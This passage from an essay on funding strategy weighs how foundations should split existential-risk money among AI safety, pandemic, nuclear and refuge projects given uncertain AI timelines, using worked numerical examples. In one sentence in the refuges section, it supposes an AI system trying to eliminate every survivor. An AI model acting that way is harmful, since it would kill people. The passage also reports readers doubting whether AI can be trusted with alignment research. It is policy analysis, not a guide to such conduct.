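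Refuges are for a worse case, in which nearly everyone outside them dies. A small group would live in isolation with enough supplies and skills to start again. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, built to withstand biological and chemical attack, but *The four pillars* notes that these would cover only about 0.2% of the world's population, and only until the food ran out. Long isolation is also difficult. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, an experimental complex in Arizona, and the oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in.

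Staffing a refuge with a permanent crew of 100, at $200,000 a person, would cost $20 million a year on top of the cost of the building. That might be worthwhile if extinction-level pathogens are a serious possibility, whenever AI arrives. A refuge would offer little protection against an AI system trying to eliminate every survivor. Governments could also mistake a large secret refuge for preparation for war, so its operators should be open about its purpose.

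### Crisis communication between nuclear powers

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send and translate. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June, and it was working about ten weeks later. Its successors are still in use, which makes it a rare example of a project that was quick to install and has lasted.

Installing a crisis hotline is easier than getting officials to use it. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A private funder can't make officials answer, but it can pay for exercises, unofficial meetings and research on how each side would interpret the other's messages. This work costs perhaps a few million dollars a year and maintains contacts that are slow to rebuild.

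AI gives crisis communication a new purpose. A forged video of a president announcing an attack would be less dangerous if the other government could check it within minutes over a secure line. Faster military decisions also leave less time for talking, so the two sides need to agree on procedures in advance. The evidence is historical, because nobody can run a controlled trial on nuclear war, and historians disagree about how much direct lines have calmed past crises. A leader could also use a direct line to bluff. Still, crisis communication is cheap enough that it could be worth funding even if the existential risk from nuclear war is as small as Ord estimates.

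### Projects that depend on one timeline

Large arsenal reductions help mainly if AI comes late. New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It was fairly quick for an arms control treaty, but nearly eight years passed between its signing in April 2010 and the February 2018 deadline for meeting its limits. For a funder with the five-year median used above, there is only a 29% chance that transformative AI will still be absent after that long. New academic fields have the same problem, since a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not lead a research group until 2037.

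Other projects pay off mainly if AI comes early. Testing whether one company's current model will help somebody make a pathogen is urgent, but the company will replace that model within months. Briefing the officials who would handle an AI emergency in 2028 is valuable if they are still in office when it happens. If AI arrives in 2045, the test results and briefings will be of little use, although the methods and habits they established may survive.

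The times below are rough judgements that assume adequate funding.

| Project | First useful | Effect lasts | Works against AI-assisted attack | Cheap to postpone | Main possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | 1–3 years | 10–20 years | Yes | Until a pandemic starts | False security if stock expires |
| Far-UVC lamps | Weeks in one building, many years nationally | About 5 years per lamp | Depends on the pathogen | Lamps yes, trials no | Ozone |
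| Air filters | Weeks in one building | Years, with new filters | Yes | Yes | Noise, so people switch them off |
| Metagenomic early warning | 1–3 years | While funded | Probably | No | False alarms |
| DNA synthesis screening | Under 1 year for US grantees | While updated | Partly | No | Leak of dangerous sequences |
| Food without sunlight | 2–3 years for plans and pilots | Decades, if people update the plans | Yes, if crops are the target | Until a disaster starts | Small |
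| Refuges | 3–10 years | While staffed | Against pathogens | Partly | Other states suspect war plans |
| Crisis communication | Months to 2 years | Decades, if both sides maintain it | Helps to expose forgeries | No | Bluffing |
| Large arsenal reductions | 5–10 years or more | Until the treaty lapses | Indirectly | No | Instability if one side cheats |
| New academic fields | About 10 years | Decades | Depends on the subject | No | Spread of dangerous knowledge |
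| Safeguards on current AI models | Weeks to months | Until the next model | Yes | No | False security |

### Whether short-timeline work transfers

The leading comment under Ord's essay claims that short-timeline work transfers better to long timelines than the reverse. The Washington–Moscow hotline supports this claim, since frightened governments installed it in a hurry and it has been useful for over sixty years. Similarly, a stockpile bought in case of a pandemic in 2028 would still protect people in 2038. But a treaty that would not reduce any warheads until 2036 does nothing about a war in 2029.

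But speed can make work less durable. The White House could issue its DNA policy without waiting for Congress, and a future president can withdraw it just as easily. A law would have taken longer and been harder to undo. The British filter trial shows that a rushed, undersized version of a good idea can also produce a negative result that puts people off the idea for years. And if campaigners tell officials that disaster is two years away, the officials may stop listening to them in the third year.

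Long-term projects begun years earlier have sometimes provided what an emergency needed. Companies spent two decades developing the screening methods that the 2026 policy now makes compulsory, and scientists' continued work on a coronavirus between outbreaks helped make it possible to develop Covid-19 vaccines so quickly. A similar project starting today might not be ready in time, so the case against slow projects is stronger for new ones than for existing ones, and it is a poor reason to cancel a programme that is close to finishing.

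*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even research that people have no hope of finishing can keep its value. AI systems may soon be able to do much of the research, but somebody has to direct them. If people have already worked out which questions matter and what a good answer would look like, they can hand the unfinished work to an AI. Without that groundwork, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The argument is about theoretical research on AI alignment, but it could also apply to biosecurity.

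Readers raised several objections. One thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from urgent work, and that a mistaken approach could lead the AI astray. Others doubted that people could trust the AI, or that the companies controlling most of the computing power would let it work on unfashionable subjects. One also suspected that theorists like the argument because it gives them a reason to carry on as before.

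A research programme's value if AI comes early can matter even when it is only a tenth of its value if AI comes late. Suppose a programme is worth 10 if AI comes late, and there is an 80% chance that AI comes early. If the programme were worthless on an early timeline, its expected value would be 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it is worth 1 on that timeline, its expected value is 2.8, or 40% more. That gain is real, but too small to make a programme competitive if it was far behind the alternatives.

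Some kinds of work are easier to hand over to AI than others. A reader compared the problem to research on ageing, where AI may analyse the data very well but can't collect twenty years of measurements in a week. Disease samples and diplomatic contacts also take years to build up. The argument for handing work over also depends on a gap between when AI can do the research and when it ends the danger. If the gap is short, the research handed over would be of little use. If AI makes pathogens easier to design before it makes defence easier, the gap could be the most dangerous period.

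### The price of robustness

A project that does fairly well on every timeline is attractive to a funder who can't predict when AI will arrive. But a mix of specialised projects can do better whatever happens. The numbers here are invented and show the good done by $10 million:

| Use of the money | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Project designed for early AI | 10 | 2 |
| Project designed for late AI | 1 | 12 |
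| Robust project | 5 | 5 |
| Half to each specialised project | 5.5 | 7 |

The mix beats the robust project on both timelines, although each half of the mix does badly on one of them. A funder who judged projects individually and rejected any with a low score would have chosen the worst plan. The robust project would have to score more than about 6.2 on both timelines to beat each possible mix of the two specialised projects on at least one.

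A risk-neutral funder who gives early arrival an 80% chance wouldn't choose the equal split either. The project designed for early AI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, against 5 for the robust project and 3.2 for the one designed for late AI. If returns didn't diminish, the early-AI project should get all the money. With the square-root returns used earlier, the best division is about 67% for early AI, 24% for the robust project and 10% for late AI. The robust project gets a share because the first money spent on it has high returns, and a risk-neutral funder gives it no extra credit for doing equally well in both cases.

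Set-up costs can reverse the result. If each programme needs $2.5 million for staff and offices before it achieves anything, running two leaves only $5 million for the work itself. The equal mix then scores 2.75 if AI comes soon and 3.5 if it comes late, while a single robust project has $7.5 million left and scores 3.75 in both cases. A foundation with $10 million for other existential risks may therefore do best to fund one project fully, such as respirators. A foundation with $500 million can also afford arms control specialists who will be useful only if AI comes late, provided it keeps them on after the next sudden advance in AI.

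## Setting the shares and revising them

How much a foundation should give to pandemic and nuclear work depends partly on what other funders already pay for. In 2025 and 2026, several of the best-known funders and advisers moved further towards AI, although most gave reasons that had little to do with AI timelines.

### What funders and advisers do now

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Technical AI safety received $157 million, up from $46 million a year earlier. Berger praises the biosecurity programme but gives no total for it, so readers can't calculate the split between the two from his letter. He writes that Coefficient spreads its AI grants across many possible futures. It has a team preparing for short timelines, but he mentions none for long ones.

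Even Coefficient's case for biosecurity is partly about AI. In a call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving (2026) argued that AI could make it easier for attackers to develop new biological weapons. Respirators bought for this reason would still be useful if AI came late, so Coefficient may have a fair-sized hedge without having planned one.

80,000 Hours changed course because of timelines. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it explained that AGI by 2030 seemed plausible, though "far from guaranteed", and that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It admitted that other fields would become more neglected, called the decision a bet, and suggested that somebody else could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

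It also promised to identify signs that the new plan was wrong. One reader, untanglerfish, asked it to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) writes that it would change its activities if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gives no such figures or review date.

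The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to new projects, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers had more valuable things to do, that some of their favourite grants created legal risks for the charity housing the fund, and that many other funders had entered AI safety. The managers didn't discuss late timelines. The fund had a broad remit, but in practice it had already narrowed mostly to AI.

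EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with about $1 million to start. The new fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, because its team sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has limited expertise in them. These reasons can reinforce each other, since a fund without a biosecurity specialist is less likely to notice good biosecurity projects.

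Longview Philanthropy is closing a broader fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million since 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) explains that running a public fund takes sustained attention and that Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors. The stated reasons again don't involve AI timelines.

These are small sums. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient gave one AI safety group, Redwood Research, $36 million in a single grant. That is more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. But the closures leave ordinary donors with fewer ways to support work on several risks at once. Longview now directs them to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which had relied solely on Longview's own fund and the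 Long-Term Future Fund to choose its grants.

Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). They don't expect to give it everything, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. They will hold the rest until they finish more evaluations in early 2027. Donors can also give directly to the nuclear fund or to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

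Broad funding shrank as each organisation that closed a fund concentrated on what it did best. None of them argued that late AI was too unlikely to prepare for.

### Sizing the hedge against everyone's spending

A foundation that decides 5% of existential-risk money should go to work that pays off if AI comes late shouldn't simply apply the 5% to its own budget. Let *s* be the right share, *T* the total that all the relevant funders spend, and *O* what they already spend on such work. The gap is

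*s* × *T* − *O*

If funders spend $2 billion a year in total and already give $70 million to this work, the gap is 0.05 × 2,000 − 70 = $30 million. If they already give $100 million, there is no gap.

Total AI safety funding is hard to estimate. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists rough estimates for the main funders that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Its 2026 figure for Coefficient is $1 billion, which looks too high. Smith reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes, and EA Funds puts Coefficient's 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities at $1 billion. Unless Coefficient gives well over $2 billion, spending another $1 billion on AI safety would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals.

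Estimating *O* is harder still. A funder who classifies grants by subject will count some spending that doesn't belong in the hedge and miss some that does. Some biosecurity spending, such as tests of current AI models, pays off mainly if AI comes early. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity in its AI resilience programme, so some of what the bulletin counts as AI safety money may belong in the hedge. Government spending also counts, but only as far as it would help in the worst cases.

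Once several funders know about a gap, each can reasonably hope that another will fill it. Suppose four foundations share the same values and agree that filling the $30 million gap would do as much good as $45 million spent on AI. Any of them should pay if the others won't. If two pay, the second $30 million is wasted. Suppose they can't talk to one another, and all follow the same rule of paying with some fixed probability. Let *q* be the chance that each one holds back. A foundation gains from paying only if the other three hold back, so the best rule satisfies

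45 × *q*³ = 30

which gives *q* = 87%. The chance that all four hold back is *q*⁴, or 58%. With only two foundations, it would be 44%. More potential donors can therefore make it less likely that anyone pays, even when they all want the same thing.

Funders can solve most of this by talking to each other. *Closing the LTFF* describes a useful rule from Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking scheme. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the four largest funders in the bulletin agreed that there was a $30 million gap, then based on its 2026 estimates, Coefficient would pay $17.6 million, Longview $6.2 million, the OpenAI Foundation $4.4 million and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, $1.8 million. Each would give less than 2% of its AI safety budget.

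### Who should do the work

A community also has to decide who works on which risk. Comparative advantage means giving each job to the person who sacrifices least by taking it, who may not be the person who is best at it. Suppose a community wants to fill one post in AI safety and one in biosecurity, and two people could do either:

| | Value in AI safety | Value in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 9 | 6 |
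| Machine-learning engineer | 10 | 2 |

Both would do more good in AI safety, but the virologist would produce 6 in biosecurity instead of 9, while the engineer would produce 2 instead of 10. The total is therefore 16 with the virologist in biosecurity and 11 with the engineer there. If the community had two equally useful AI posts and no great need for a biosecurity specialist, both should take the AI jobs, for a total of 19. People can therefore use comparative advantage to fill a portfolio, but somebody has to decide first what the portfolio needs.

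The same reasoning applies to AI timelines. Todd described three scenarios to Qureshi, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A community can ask a senior official to plan for AGI by 2029 and a student to plan for the plateau.

This only works if people hear about both kinds of job. 80,000 Hours accepts that not everyone should work on AI and still lists some unrelated roles, but it has raised its standard for including them. A virologist who reads only about AI careers may never learn that the biosecurity post is vacant.

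### Keeping money in reserve

An unspent reserve is another kind of hedge, because a funder can wait to see which risk matters most and then pay for work on it. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord argues that research on a specific danger tends to be more useful shortly before the danger arrives, when people can see the problem more clearly. Recruiting, training and choosing a direction are more useful early, because later work builds on them. A reserve therefore suits purchases such as masks better than work that depends on experienced people.

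*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to conclude, tentatively, that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AGI safety each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. Shorter timelines raise the recommended rate because money left over when AGI arrives may be useless. Ignoring investment returns, a funder that spends 5% a year still has 77% of its capital after five years, while one that spends 35% has only 12%. Spending 35% a year may be right for AI, but it leaves little for anything else if AGI arrives late.

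Coefficient has also been spending faster outside AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* notes that Coefficient halved its cost-effectiveness standard in 2026, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000. Coefficient expects much more money from future donors, but admits that this depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", apparently shares in AI companies.

AI stocks make a bad reserve against late AI. Suppose a funder has $100 million to set aside, and AI stocks triple if AI comes early but lose 70% if it comes late. With a 70% chance of early arrival, the stocks would be worth $219 million on average, while bonds would stay at $100 million. But if AI comes late, the stocks would be worth only $30 million. A funder who plans to spend heavily on AI safety if AI comes early may want the stocks, but one preparing for pandemics in case AI comes late should prefer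 the bonds.

A reserve also needs a release rule, or its managers will be tempted to spend it on AI during the next wave of excitement. Giving What We Can has a simple rule. If its 2027 evaluations don't find a fund it can rely on, its researchers expect to choose grants themselves with help from outside experts, so the money won't stay unspent indefinitely.

### Revising after five years without transformative AI

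The earlier three-timeline example gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in 5 years, 30% in 20 and 20% in 75. The expected exposure to another risk of 0.1% a year was 2.29%. Suppose five years pass and AI hasn't arrived. The first timeline is now impossible, and the other two keep their old proportions:

- 20-year timeline: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, with 15 years left
- 75-year timeline: 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 40%, with 70 years left

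The exposure is 1.49% over 15 years and 6.76% over 70, so the new expected exposure is

0.6 × 1.49% + 0.4 × 6.76% = 3.60%

That is 57% more than before. In the earlier example of a $1.1 billion budget, where doubling a field's budget halved the value of its next dollar, funding for pandemic work would rise from $100 million to about $149 million if the value of AI work stayed the same. The increase is smaller for projects that don't last. One that works for ten years could originally act on 0.75% of exposure and could now act on 1.00%.

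The funder will also have learned something about AI during those five years. Evidence of rapid progress could cancel most of the increase, and evidence of a stall could add to it:

| After five years without transformative AI | 20-year timeline | 75-year timeline | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other evidence | 60% | 40% | 3.60% |
| Evidence three times as likely on the 20-year timeline | 82% | 18% | 2.45% |
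| Evidence three times as likely on the 75-year timeline | 33% | 67% | 5.01% |

Part of the jump to 3.60% comes from putting all the probability on three dates. For a funder with a smooth distribution, a five-year median and an 80% range of 1.7 to 15 years, the expected exposure is 0.72% today and would be 0.66% after five years without AI arriving. It falls slightly because this funder would still expect AI fairly soon. If the same funder gives a 5% chance to AI never arriving, and counts 75 years of exposure in that case, the figure rises from 1.04% to 1.24% over the same five years. So missed dates justify a larger hedge mainly for funders who already gave some probability to very long delays. Those who didn't should ask whether their distribution was too narrow.

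### When to review

Opinion about timelines can change faster than research organizations can hire. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but opinion swung back before he published it. Berger writes in his letter that timelines sometimes seem to get longer in the summer and shorter in the winter. A foundation should therefore review its hedge at the same time each year and leave multi-year grants alone unless its timeline estimate has changed a lot.

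Some dates deserve a fuller review because well-known forecasts can be checked then. The table lists three suggested dates, along with events that should prompt a review whenever they happen.

| Review | Evidence that should shrink the hedge | Evidence that should enlarge it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Outsiders confirm that a company relies on automated researchers alone | No company is close, and research has stopped speeding up |
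| January 2031 | AI runs long research projects in several fields with little supervision | Benchmark scores keep rising but research and the economy hardly change |
| January 2032 | Forecasters who disagreed in 2026 now agree on a date a few years away | Progress has stalled and investors are leaving |
| Whenever it happens | A government pays for the respirators or early-warning system itself | The United States and China agree to a binding halt, or a major funder leaves biosecurity |

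The 2028 review tests the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The 2031 review comes after the year that 80,000 Hours and untanglerfish both mention, and the 2032 review comes five years after January 2027. The last row matters because the right share also depends on how dangerous and neglected the other risks are. If a government buys 30 million respirators, a private funder should move its respirator money elsewhere, even if AI looks further away than before.

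A foundation should write these conditions down before it knows the results. It should be free to override them, because they can be wrong, but it should have to explain publicly why it did.

### How a hedge goes wrong

A foundation can easily make the mistake of relabelling old grants, such as an existing pandemic programme, as a hedge without changing what it pays for. Staff can check for this by asking which grants they would drop if the probability of late AI halved, and which they would add if it doubled. If they can't name any, timelines aren't influencing the budget. The grants may still be excellent, but the foundation should defend them on their own merits.

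An argument that appears in both the forecast and the budget paper is a sign that the foundation has counted the same doubt twice, once in the probability and once in a reserved share. The foundation should remove the argument from one document and see how much of the hedge is left.

Revisions can also go in only one direction. In the three-timeline case, the 75-year timeline has a 20% probability. In five years, there is a 50% chance that AI will have arrived, which would reduce this probability to zero, and a 50% chance that it won't have, which would raise it to 40%, so the average is still 20%. A funder who can predict that its estimate will be higher on average next year should raise it now.

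Unequal treatment of the evidence is a better sign of bias than a run of changes in the same direction, which can also occur without bias. For example, a foundation that weighs the evidence fairly might raise its pandemic budget slightly in several quiet years, then cut it sharply after an AI breakthrough. But if it cuts that budget after every impressive new model and merely sets a new date whenever a predicted one passes, it is protecting its forecast. A biosecurity team does the same if it treats every AI delay as a reason for more money and every advance as hype.

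Funders may also believe a hedge exists when no one is funding it. One sign is that each funder can name another that covers the case where AI arrives late, but nobody can name the grants. A foundation could check in about a week by asking those other funders what they paid for last year and whether they will pay again.
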